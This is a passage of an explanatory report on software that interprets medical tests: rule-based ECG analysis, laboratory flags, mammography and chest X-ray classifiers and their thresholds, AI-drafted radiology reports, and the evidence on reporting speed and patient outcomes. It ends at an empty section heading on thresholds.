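# Automated interpretation of medical test results: errors, faster reporting, clinician oversight and liability

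## What does software do between a medical test and its report?

Automated interpretation of medical tests is the use of software to judge what a blood sample, heart tracing or scan means for the patient. Doctors and laboratory scientists once made that judgement unaided. Engineers began processing electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) by computer in the late 1950s, and by 1982 a hospital could buy a machine that printed an interpretation at the bedside in under ten seconds. Laboratory computers routinely mark abnormal blood results. More recently, software has begun to score mammograms (X-rays of the breast) for suspicion of cancer and write whole radiology reports.

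A clinician checks much of this output before anyone acts on it, but not all. How far a mistake can get depends on the kind of program that made it and on which steps between test and treatment a person still checks.

### The path of a test

That path has six stages: acquisition, measurement, interpretation, report, sign-off and action. Interpretation is the judgement of what a measurement or image means for the patient, as distinct from the measurement itself. Sign-off is the act by which a clinician takes responsibility for a report and releases it. Traditionally the work fell out roughly like this:

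| Stage | Blood test | ECG | X-ray or scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Nurse or phlebotomist draws the blood | Nurse or technician attaches the electrodes | Radiographer takes the images |
| Measurement | Laboratory analyser, run by a technologist | Doctor, with ruler or calipers | Radiologist |
| Interpretation | Doctor who ordered the test | Doctor, often a cardiologist | Radiologist |
| Report | Laboratory prints the number beside its usual range | Doctor writes a few lines | Radiologist dictates prose |
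| Sign-off | Technologist or laboratory doctor | Doctor, often a cardiologist | Radiologist |
| Action | Doctor who ordered the test | Doctor treating the patient | Doctor who ordered the scan |

Interpretation comes after the report in some medical tests and is part of the report in others. In 1981 the pathologist George Lundberg described laboratory testing as a "brain-to-brain loop" of nine steps, which *Challenges with communication of critical laboratory results in a resource-limited setting* lists as ordering, collection, identification, transportation, separation, analysis, reporting, interpretation and action. The laboratory reports a number, and the doctor who receives it works out what it means. To help with this, a good laboratory report includes the units, the method, the reference limits and, where needed, a comment, according to *Blood-based biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease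 diagnosis*. An X-ray has no number to send, and the radiologist's interpretation is the report, so software that writes the report also interprets the image. ECGs fall in between, because the machine provides the tracing and a set of printed statements about it on the same sheet.

A lot of the software used between a medical test and its report doesn't interpret anything. In *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting*, a design document from the company Xylemed, Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) list programs that choose a report template, transcribe dictation, import measurements and catch a report that has "left" in one paragraph and "right" in another. They want each function validated separately because formatting a template and suggesting a finding carry very different risks. That seems right, and this report is concerned with software that suggests findings.

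### Fixed rules

The oldest interpreting programs apply rules that people wrote. An ECG program starts with the raw signal, usually ten seconds recorded from twelve leads, each showing the heart from a different angle. The software described in Philips' *The new generation in ECG interpretation* (2022) samples every lead 8,000 times a second, gives the operator feedback on signal quality, and checks for 19 ways someone might have swapped or misplaced the electrodes. It then finds the beats, groups those of similar shape, averages the largest group into one representative beat, and measures that beat's intervals and heights.

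The software then applies its rules. GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019) sets out one program's rules in full. The program identifies the rhythm first, because later rules depend on it. If a pacemaker is driving the main pumping chambers, the program does not look for a heart attack. It checks in turn for pacing, atrial flutter, rhythms that start in the wrong part of the upper chambers, normal sinus rhythm and junctional rhythm (one that starts between the upper and lower chambers). For "normal sinus rhythm" it requires small waves from the upper chambers, called P waves, that have the normal direction, are consistently timed with the main beats and occur 60 to 100 times a minute. If the PR interval, the delay between the upper chambers firing and the lower ones, is 210 milliseconds or longer, the program adds "with 1st degree AV block", meaning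 that the signal is slow to reach the lower chambers.

The program checks for atrial fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, last, when no other rhythm has fitted. It identifies atrial fibrillation if the gaps between beats vary by more than 15% of their average in no organised pattern, with no regular activity in the upper chambers, or if the upper chambers are firing more than 400 times a minute. If neither condition is met, the printout may read "Undetermined Rhythm".

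A major advantage of a rule-based ECG program is that anyone can trace a wrong statement back to a bad measurement or an unsuitable rule. But the program uses only the ECG, so even a flawless one would report a normal ECG as normal when the patient is having a heart attack. GE Healthcare cites a study of 391,208 patients with heart attacks in which the first ECG in the emergency department was normal in 30,759, or about 8%.

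Both makers require a physician to review the output, and physicians do change it. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, compared GE's printed statements with the signed versions of 159,630 ECGs at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. Physicians had altered 31.3% of them. Any difference in wording counted, so this is not an error rate, but some of the changes were substantial. Among the altered reports that had originally contained "anterior infarct" (damage to the front wall of the heart), physicians removed the phrase from 44.6%. The share of reports altered fell from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023, as newer versions of the program came into use. Chiu and colleagues suggest that the software improved, but the share would also have fallen if physicians had become less inclined to correct it, and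 counts of edits cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Laboratories use simpler rules, usually comparing a result with a reference interval, the range that covers 95% of a healthy group. A laboratory needs at least 120 healthy people to establish one, according to *What's in a number*. About 5% of people without disease therefore fall outside the interval, according to Timbrell (2024) in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*, and a healthy person's chance of an abnormal flag rises with every test ordered. If twenty tests were independent of one another, that person would have a 64% chance of at least one abnormal flag (1 − 0.95²⁰). A clinical decision limit instead marks the value associated with disease, regardless of the spread among healthy people. Laboratories also use limits to decide which results can be released by rules alone, a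 practice called autoverification. One laboratory set the window for HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, at 4.5% to 7.5%, according to *Establishment and application of autoverification system for HbA1c testing*.

### Classifiers and their thresholds

No one can describe an early breast cancer with a few fixed measurements, so for images developers turned to classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples. They collect thousands of images with known outcomes and repeatedly adjust a neural network's internal numbers until images with disease tend to score higher than images without it. They then fix those numbers. The network gives each new image a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no.

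Different products score examinations on different scales. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed mammography studies in which one product counted an examination as suspicious at a score of 53.4 or higher, another counted any score above 30, and a third used a scale that stops at 10. Some research teams used the maker's default threshold, while others chose one to meet a target, such as flagging about 4% of women. The threshold is the only part of a classifier that a hospital can reasonably ask to change, and seeing the effect of a change requires a few measures of accuracy.

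Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. Both start from whether the patient has the disease, but a doctor reading a result needs to know how often such results are wrong. The false discovery rate is the share of tests called abnormal that are normal, and the false omission rate is the share of tests called normal that are abnormal.

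In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs 10,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which show a serious finding, through a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The software catches 95 of the 100 and misses 5. Of the other 9,900 X-rays, it correctly clears 9,405 and raises a false alarm on 495. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, about 16%, are therefore correct, a false discovery rate of 84%. It marks 9,410 X-rays normal, and 5 of those results are wrong, or about 1 in 1,900. The program's normal results are much more reliable than its alarms, even though its sensitivity and specificity are equal.

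This lopsidedness comes from the rarity of the disease. In the example, 1% of chest X-rays show disease, which is the low end of the 1% to 20% range that *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives for real practice. At 20%, with the same software, 1,900 of 2,300 alarms would be right (83%), but 100 of 7,700 "normal" results would be wrong (1 in 77). A hospital choosing a product by its sensitivity and specificity therefore also has to consider how common the disease is among its patients.

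Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is the least useful of these measures when disease is rare. A program that called all 10,000 X-rays normal would be 99% accurate if 100 of them showed disease. *Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* tested general-purpose chatbots on ECG images. ChatGPT-5 was 87.1% accurate for first-degree AV block, the slow conduction that GE's program identifies by measuring the PR interval. But ChatGPT-5's sensitivity was zero, because it answered "no" for all 70 tracings, including the nine that showed the condition.

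Now move the threshold. Suppose that the scores of healthy patients and those of diseased patients each form a bell curve of the same width. Two 95s then fix how far apart the curves lie, and the results at any other threshold follow. For the same 10,000 X-rays:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right | "Normal" results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
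| Low | 99% | 83% | 99 | 1 | 1,683 | 6% | 1 in about 8,200 |
| Middle | 95% | 95% | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% | 1 in about 1,900 |
| High | 83% | 99% | 83 | 17 | 99 | 46% | 1 in about 580 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 12 more patients but adds 396 false alarms, or 33 for each extra patient found. Lowering it from middle to low finds only 4 more, with 297 false alarms for each. The last few cases always add the most false alarms per patient found, and only a better classifier, one that pushes the two curves further apart, can reduce both missed cases and false alarms at once.

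Changing the threshold has the same effect in real software. One study in the review by Sossavi and colleagues used 257,671 Danish mammograms to simulate replacing one of the two radiologists with software. It tested two cut-offs on the same product, 9.57 to match human sensitivity and 9.71 to match human specificity. At the lower cut-off, the screening programme would have found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 3.36% of women for more tests. At the higher one, it would have found 5.13 and recalled 2.71%. Lowering the cut-off by 0.14 on a ten-point scale would therefore have found 0.4 more cancers per 1,000 examinations, with 6.5 more recalls. Two radiologists had found 5.74 and recalled 2.70%, which was better than the results with software at either cut-off.

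### Models that write the report

A yes-or-no result leaves out most of what a radiologist would put in a report. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Huang, Neill and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. A classifier that detects pneumothorax gives the same answer for a patient who has just arrived, for whom it may be an emergency, as for one whose pneumothorax is already known and whose lung is re-expanding with a drainage tube in place.

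Vision-language models take images and text as input and write text. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* describes their two main parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a large set of numbers that represent its features. A text decoder then writes the report one word at a time, using a mechanism called attention to weigh the relevant image features for each word.

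*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented model in hospital use, which comes from Northwestern Medicine, a system of 12 hospitals around Chicago. The model covers plain X-rays of every part of the body. When the radiographer finishes, the hospital's record system sends the images to a server, which crops their black borders and arranges them on a single square of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, with the new examination on the right half and one earlier examination on the left. The earlier images let the model report whether something has grown, shrunk or stayed the same.

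The image encoder, a network of 86 million adjustable numbers (small by present standards), divides the square image into 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and computes features from the patches and their relations to one another. The text decoder is a language model of 125 million adjustable numbers. It receives the image features and a short text giving the name of the procedure, the ordering doctor's reason for the examination, the name and age of the earlier examination, and the name of the radiologist who will read the images. Radiologists differ in how they phrase things, so including the name presumably steers the draft towards that radiologist's usual wording.

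The decoder then writes a draft report, with a median time of 3 seconds from input to finished draft. The draft appears inside a template in the dictation software that radiologists already use, so they can compare it with the images, correct it and sign it. Radiologists who worked this way spent about 15% less time on documentation. Huang and colleagues measured how much the radiologists changed the drafts by counting the words substituted, added or deleted before signing, as a share of the draft's length. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other body parts. This measure doesn't distinguish edits that corrected mistakes from those that reflected a radiologist's preferences.

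Northwestern trained the model on its own archive of images and reports. The model therefore learns to write what a Northwestern radiologist would have written about an image, which does not always match what was wrong with the patient. If the radiologists habitually missed something, the model's drafts will omit it too.

A model that writes free-text reports also has no threshold to adjust, and measuring its sensitivity and specificity requires someone to sort its reports into normal and abnormal afterwards. Huang and colleagues did this in 2023 with an earlier, chest-only version of the model, trained on 900,000 X-rays, using 500 examinations from emergency departments. The model's sensitivity for any abnormality was 84.8% and its specificity 98.5%, compared with 91.5% and 97.0% for the remote radiologists who had covered those departments overnight. The model missed about 25 of the 164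 abnormal X-rays, while the remote radiologists missed about 14. It wrongly flagged about 5 of the 336 normal ones, while they flagged about 10. Both were judged against the report of a hospital radiologist who had already seen the remote radiologist's version, so the comparison probably favors the remote radiologists slightly. Still, the model was less likely than they were to flag an X-ray as abnormal, although no one had deliberately set it that way.

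The later Northwestern study also shows that rare findings are hard to detect reliably, even for good software. A second program scanned the drafts for a pneumothorax that was both urgent and unexpected. It ran in shadow mode, on live cases but with its output hidden from the people treating the patients. Among 97,651 X-rays, 33 met the full definition, and the program flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 72.7%. Its specificity was 99.9%, yet 54 of its 78 flags fell outside the definition. The flags still had some value, since 56 of the 78 patients did have a pneumothorax. But when the target appears in only one in 3,000 images, even one false alarm per thousand patients without it produces more false alarms than true ones.

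Vision-language models vary widely in quality. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three chest radiologists rated reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing who or what had written them. They found an unacceptable and clinically significant miss in 13.9% of ratings of the radiologists' reports. For the five models, the rate ranged from 5.3% (AIRead, from the company Soombit.ai) to 43.0% (Lingshu, from Alibaba). The ranking is less conclusive because Soombit.ai is among the authors' affiliations and because all five models worked from the day's X-ray alone, with no earlier image or clinical information. This puts models built to use both, such as Microsoft's MAIRA-2, at a disadvantage.

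Its successor, MAIRA-X, was trained on a larger dataset of 3.1 million examinations of 806,000 patients at the Mayo Clinic, with particular attention to the tubes and catheters that intensive-care patients carry. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind review of 600 cases by nine radiologists. They found at least one critical error in 4.6% of the model's reports and 3.0% of the original reports, and would have left 79.4% of the model's reports unchanged, compared with 84.5% of the originals. Sharma and colleagues call the critical-error rates comparable, although their own test found the difference statistically significant. The difference was small, and no radiologist had edited the model's reports before the review.

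### Four degrees of automation

Hospitals can install the same classifier, or the same report-writing model, in quite different places, and the place settles what an error does.

Triage software moves suspicious tests to the front of the reading queue, but someone still reads every test. A false alarm slightly delays the reading of other patients' tests, and a missed abnormality leaves the patient's test to be read in its usual turn. ECG machines can similarly flag urgent results on the printout. Philips' program can print a prominent warning for acute heart attack, widespread lack of blood flow to the heart, complete heart block or an extremely fast heart rate.

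Software can also act as a second reader. Most European breast-screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and the software replaces one of them. In the 13 studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, the most common arrangement kept a human to settle cases in which the software and the radiologist disagreed. Recalling every woman flagged by either one, without that human check, can greatly increase recalls. In a simulation on German data, this approach would have recalled up to 25.5% of women, against 13.4% with two radiologists, and found the same number of cancers. In a more limited role, the software only marks suspicious spots on the image while the radiologist reads it, without counting as a reader.

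The software can write a draft report, which a clinician then edits and signs. Northwestern works this way, and ECG departments have in effect done so since the 1980s. Clinicians still review every case, but they now start from the software's interpretation.

Autonomous reporting is the release of a result that no clinician has read. Autoverified blood tests are the everyday example, and a few imaging systems now report alone as well. A system can also report some results alone and refer the rest to clinicians. In one Danish simulation, software cleared mammograms that scored under 5 out of 10 and recalled women who scored above 9.989, both without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest. Breast screening researchers tend to call this triage too, which is confusing because triage can also mean reordering a queue in which someone still reads every image. In a Swedish trial, radiologists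 did read every mammogram, with one reading those that scored 1 to 9 and two reading those that scored 10.

The choice of threshold from the table depends on which of these positions the software occupies. If a program only reorders a queue, the middle row's 495 false alarms are a nuisance, and a radiologist will still read the 5 X-rays it misses. If a program clears patients alone, the 5 patients it misses go home without a radiologist reading their X-rays. Anyone setting a threshold for that job will want the low row, and will need people to read the 1,782 X-rays it flags.

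American billing rules classify such software differently. *CPT Appendix S*, the American Medical Association's (AMA) guide to describing billable services, sorts it into assistive, augmentative and autonomous classes. A 2026 revision sharpened the definitions but kept the three classes, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. An earlier version of the scheme, *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, divides the autonomous class by how much a doctor must do to stop the software. At level I, the software reaches a conclusion, but a doctor must act before anything happens. At level II, it starts treatment, with an alert and a chance to override. At level III, it starts treatment, which continues unless a doctor takes the initiative to contest it.

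## How much faster are the reports, and does speed help patients?

A claim that software makes reporting faster may refer to any of three intervals. Writing time is how long a clinician spends producing the report. Turnaround time runs from the test to the signed report, and most of it is usually waiting. Time to treatment runs from the test until someone acts on the result. Drafting software aims to shorten writing time and triage software aims to shorten turnaround time, but a large reduction in either can leave time to treatment unchanged.

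### Writing time

The 15% saving at Northwestern comes from a before-and-after comparison. Huang and colleagues took 11,980 X-rays that radiologists had reported from the model's drafts between November 2023 and April 2024, and matched them with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they first used it. Average documentation time fell by 29.4 seconds, or 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error was 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Leaving out any one radiologist did not change the result. Radiologists who never used the model showed no change in speed over the same period, so it is unlikely that reporting had simply become faster in general.

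The comparison was not randomized, though. A limited group of radiologists had access to the model and called up its drafts by choosing a template. They may have done so more often for X-rays that suited the model, and matching chest X-rays with other chest X-rays would not fully correct for that.

Huang and colleagues found no drop in report quality on the measures they used. Radiologists rated 800 reports, half from before the model was introduced and half from after, without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones, roughly 1 in 700 in each group. These counts leave out errors that nobody noticed.

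The time saved seems to depend heavily on the radiologist. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists in Munich report the same 50 chest X-rays twice, once unaided and once with software that suggested the next words as they typed. Mean writing time, from first keystroke to last, fell 7.8%, from 114.3 to 105.4 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.08). One radiologist saved 27%, another saved 11%, and the third took 9% longer. That radiologist accepted 41% of the suggestions, while the other two accepted about two thirds.

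Pellegrini and colleagues also report an 18% time saving on complex cases, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because they identified complex cases by how long each report had taken without software. Reports that happened to go slowly without software would tend to go faster with it even if the software did nothing, and quick ones would tend to go slower. The quick group did take 13% longer with software.

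Correcting a draft can also use up the time it saves. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies and found that the software saved time in some and added time in others. In one study, radiologists took 18.3 seconds to edit a model's draft of the impression, the short conclusion of a report, against 12.2 seconds for the radiologist baseline. They changed about 12 words instead of 6. In a study of brain MRI, software cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds. The reviewers judged none of the 101 studies to be at low risk of bias and rated the certainty of the evidence on workload as very low. Results for prostate imaging are also mixed. *Improving Early Prostate Cancer Detection Through Artificial Intelligence* lists one study in which reporting time fell from 170 to 66 seconds, one in which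 it fell only from 157 to 150 seconds, and one in which it rose from 4.03 to 4.66 minutes.

The amount of editing is not a reliable guide to the time lost. At Northwestern, radiologists rewrote about half as much of the chest drafts as of the drafts for other body parts, but Huang and colleagues detected no difference in the time saved.

### Faster reading and missed findings

*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) found much larger time savings in Singapore. Eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital reported 1,054 chest X-rays unaided, then reported the same X-rays after a four-week gap using software that put the most urgent first and offered a list of findings to accept or reject. The median time from opening an X-ray to finishing its report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays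 that the software classed as normal, it fell from 2 minutes to 12 seconds.

Some of that gain probably comes from the study's design. The assisted reading always came second, so the radiologists had already seen every X-ray. They also had to use the tool, which they could ignore in ordinary practice, and different computer systems recorded the reading times in the two sessions.

Twelve seconds is enough time to agree that an X-ray is normal, but it may not be enough to find a faint nodule that the software overlooked. Sridharan and colleagues did not measure accuracy, although they had an unaided report on every X-ray for comparison. The radiologists removed at least one of the software's suggested findings in 46.7% of cases and added one in 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the radiologists stayed vigilant. The removals are decent evidence that they were checking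 for false alarms. The low rate of additions is harder to interpret, because the software may have overlooked very little or the radiologists may have largely stopped searching.

None of these studies directly tested whether radiologists miss more when they read faster. A direct test would have the same radiologists read comparable scans with known findings at their usual pace and at a faster one, and count the misses at each speed. The reassuring quality results come from Northwestern, where radiologists sped up by about a sixth, and from Munich, where an automatic score for the main findings fell from 0.40 to 0.37 out of 1, a difference well within chance for so few X-rays. The worry is greatest for the reported time savings of 70% to 90%, for which no one counted misses.

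### Reordering the queue

Triage software changes the order in which scans are read but doesn't make anyone read faster. If 100 scans are waiting and one radiologist reads them in order of arrival, taking 5 minutes for each, a scan waits an average of about 248 minutes before the radiologist starts reading it. If software flags 10 scans scattered through the list and moves them to the front, their average wait falls to about 23 minutes, while the other 90 wait an average of 25 minutes longer.

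Reordering the reports does not change the total waiting time. Ten patients each wait 225 minutes less and 90 each wait 25 minutes more, so the 2,250 minutes saved equal the 2,250 added. Reordering can still be very worthwhile, because a 25-minute delay may not matter to a patient with a healthy chest, while a report 225 minutes sooner may matter a great deal to one with a collapsed lung.

The trade gets worse as the software flags more scans:

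| Scans flagged | Average wait if flagged | Average wait if not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 248 minutes |
| 10 of 100 | 23 minutes | 273 minutes |
| 30 of 100 | 73 minutes | 323 minutes |

A low threshold therefore delays other scans even when a radiologist reads everything, because false alarms go to the front of the queue. Patients whose abnormality the software misses fare worst, because their scans stay among the unflagged ones and they wait longer than they would have without the software.

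*Evolving and Novel Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Thoracic Imaging* describes a simulated reading test by Nam and colleagues in which reordering also helped mainly the critical cases. It cut the time to a report for critical chest X-rays from 56 minutes to 11, but only from 35 minutes to 31 for X-rays that were urgent but not critical.

SimonMed (2026), an American chain of outpatient imaging centres, announced a far bigger change in a press release. Its researchers analysed more than 510,000 X-rays of bones and joints from over 200 centres, comparing the period before a triage system was introduced in 2022 with 2025, when it was in full use. Mean turnaround for X-rays that showed a fracture fell by 83.8%, from about two days to under eight hours. SimonMed says turnaround for X-rays without fractures also improved, but gives no figure.

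Reordering alone could not have produced both results. If a tenth of the X-rays showed fractures and each of those was reported 40 hours sooner, the other nine tenths would have waited about four and a half hours longer. They waited less, so something else must have changed over those three years. SimonMed may have hired radiologists, sped up their reading, or shared work better between centres. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of such changes from the effect of the triage software, so the 83.8% does not measure what the software did.

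A small gain in capacity might have been enough, because waits rise steeply as readers approach full load. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reader, random arrivals and widely varying reading times, the average wait is the reading time multiplied by the share of the day the reader is busy and divided by the share the reader is free. If a radiologist takes 5 minutes per scan and is busy 95% of the time, each scan waits 95 minutes on average (5 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05). If each reading takes 15.5% less time, the radiologist is busy 80% of the time and the average wait falls by 82%, to 17 minutes, without any reordering of scans.

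The Singapore study reported an even larger fall in turnaround, from a mean of 876 minutes to 82, and most of it also needs another explanation. Sridharan and colleagues measured turnaround from the start of a reading session, not from when the patient had the X-ray. If the eight radiologists shared the X-rays equally, each read about 130. Saving a minute and a half on each would shorten the average wait by about 100 minutes, far less than the reported 794. The rest probably comes from how the sessions ran. The first, unaided session used the department's live worklist, while the second used a saved set of X-rays that were all available from the start.

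### Time to treatment

Whether a faster report helps the patient depends on what the hospital does next. At Northwestern, the pneumothorax program flagged X-rays a median of 24 seconds after they were taken, while radiologists called the treating team after a median of 24.5 minutes. These times aren't directly comparable, because the radiologists had already read the image when they called, whereas someone would still need to open a flagged X-ray and confirm the finding. Huang and colleagues could not observe how long that would take because the program ran in shadow mode. The program also missed nine target cases, all but one of which the radiologists had described as small, suspected or uncertain.

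Such a flag could therefore have saved a typical patient less than 25 minutes, but it could have saved a few patients hours. One emergency patient went home after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. Another, an inpatient with suspected pneumonia, had a pneumothorax that the care team noticed only when the patient's oxygen level dropped, 11 hours after the X-ray.

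The largest randomised test of triage on chest X-rays found no benefit for patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the LungIMPACT trial, which covered 93,326 chest X-rays that general practitioners had ordered at five English hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software flagged suspicious X-rays in the reading list so that staff could report them at once, and on the other days it did not. Radiologists and reporting radiographers could see the software's marks on the images in both groups, so the trial tested prioritisation and not the software's help with reading.

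Prioritisation cut the median time to a report from 47 to 34.1 hours but did not clearly speed up later care. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups, including many scans unrelated to the X-ray. Among CT scans within 14 days, which were more likely to follow from the X-ray, the median was 8 days in both groups. The 558 patients with lung cancer were diagnosed after a median of 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without. Time to treatment and cancer stage did not differ either. The uncertainty range for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so the trial is compatible with a gain of a few days but not a dramatic one.

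In a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that ran the study, trial leader Nick Woznitza said, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." English guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Across the whole trial, patients had only 172 same-day CT scans and 477 within 72 hours.

An earlier trial without AI supports that explanation. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022) tested immediate reporting by radiographers, who could send patients straight to a same-day CT. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it changed what happened to patients after the report, which LungIMPACT deliberately left unchanged. Staff at Kettering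 General Hospital now hope to combine AI with same-day CT. According to NDTV, a consultant radiographer there said that with AI a patient could leave with both X-ray and CT done and reported, though the hospital has given no figures.

The case for speed is stronger for stroke. When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors can remove it through a catheter, but the benefit shrinks as time passes. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of software that looked for a blocked artery on CT and alerted the stroke team by phone. The team could view the images and message one another in the same app. The researchers switched on the software at four Houston hospitals one after another, in a mostly random order. Among 243 patients, the procedure began 11.2 minutes sooner after arrival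 once the software was on.

Mortality fell from 31% to 13%, but patients were no more likely to regain functional independence. Treating patients 11 minutes sooner could hardly account for an 18-point drop in mortality. The mortality comparison did not adjust for differences between the groups, and the later patients had somewhat better brain scans on arrival. The 11-minute reduction is the sounder result, and it reflects the combined effect of the alert, the images and the messaging. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a before-and-after study of the same company's software, also reported faster treatment, but one of its authors works for the maker, and stroke centres are always trying to shorten these times, with or without the software.

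The evidence on heart attacks looks similar. The usual measure is door-to-balloon time, from the patient's arrival until doctors open the blocked artery. Lin and colleagues ran a trial of 43,234 patients, summarised in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, using software that alerted doctors to heart attacks on the ECG. It cut the median time in the emergency department from 96 minutes to 82. In *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed doctors the software's reading on alternate days at a hospital in Busan, South Korea. The average time was 40.0 minutes on days with the reading and 47.3 on days without it. The difference was larger for patients whose symptoms did not suggest a heart attack, at 42.3 minutes compared with 57.1. About 17% of admitted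 patients died in hospital whether or not doctors saw the reading.

Alerts shorten time to treatment when they go straight to the people who will treat the patient and treatment can start within the hour. Moving a test up the reading queue shortens that time much less when the next step is an appointment several days away. Even in stroke and heart attack, there is only limited evidence that the minutes saved improve survival or recovery.

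### Where the saved time goes

Huang and colleagues estimate that the drafts saved over 63 hours of documentation during their study, equivalent to reducing the radiologist shifts needed from about 79 to 67. These figures don't quite agree, since twelve eight-hour shifts are 96 hours, and saving 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 X-rays would save 98 hours. They did not measure what the radiologists did with the time, and they call for longer studies of productivity and burnout.

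A department can use the time saved to run fewer shifts, read more scans or spend longer on each. Reading more scans is the obvious choice where there is a backlog, and at Northwestern's speeds a radiologist could read 18% more in the same hours. But this would cancel most of the reduction in waiting time. In the textbook queue, the average wait fell from 95 minutes to 17 because the radiologist had slack. If the hospital adds scans until the radiologist is again busy 95% of the time, the average wait rises to about 80 minutes.

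Using the time saved to check X-rays more carefully might help some patients more than faster reporting. In LungIMPACT, 53 of the 558 people with lung cancer had an X-ray that the software marked as abnormal and the human report called normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both called the X-ray abnormal. That 68-day difference is far longer than the 13 hours that prioritisation cut from the reporting time. However, Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite errors by the person reporting, and some of these cancers may have been harder to see. Rechecking every disagreement would be a lot of work, since the software and the report differed on 30% of X-rays. Northwestern's saving of 29 seconds per X-ray would allow just over a minute and a half for each disagreement.

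## In what ways do automated interpretations go wrong?

When the software and the human report disagreed in LungIMPACT, either could have been wrong. Clinicians mostly err by overlooking or misjudging something. Software makes these errors too, but it also makes others, which depend on the image it receives, the patients it was designed for, and whether it produces a score or a written report.

### Poor images

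An ultrasound image depends heavily on the person holding the probe, and so does any software's interpretation of it. In *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules* (Edström, Makouei and colleagues, 2025), 20 people scanned the same five patients at a hospital in Copenhagen. Each patient had a nodule, or lump, in the thyroid gland, and one of the five was cancer. The operators ranged from medical students with two hours of thyroid training to senior ear, nose and throat trainees who used ultrasound every week. Each operator froze the image that seemed to show the nodule best, and Samsung's S-Detect program then measured the nodule and labelled it "possibly benign" or "possibly malignant".

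The program labelled an average of 71.3% of the nodules correctly, but this ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. All the operators scanned a given patient on the same machine, so the differences came mainly from which image they chose and how they outlined the nodule. The program was not clearly more accurate with skilled operators. Experts rated the experienced operators' scanning 4.3 out of 5 on average and the students' 2.6, but the program was right 72.2% of the time with the experienced operators and 74.4% with the students. Seeing the program's answer did not improve the operators' own biopsy recommendations, which were right 69.8% of the time before and 69.3% after.

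S-Detect labelled a cyst and a benign tumour correctly every time, but it recognised the one thyroid cancer in only 15% of scans. Its average accuracy was lower than the 80% it would have scored by calling every nodule benign. Five patients are far too few to tell how often S-Detect misses thyroid cancer in general, but they show that the same software can give one patient opposite results on the same day.

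Edström and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, very experienced operators performed the scans and picked the best image for the software. S-Detect's sensitivity was 98.4% in one retrospective study, *Comparison of an AI-assisted system (S-detect) and sonographers of different experience levels*, and 66.7% in another, *Thyroid Nodule Characterization*. The two studies had different patients, so image quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Still, sensitivity measured on images that experts chose is a poor guide to how the software will perform when a beginner does the scan.

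### Thresholds for other patients

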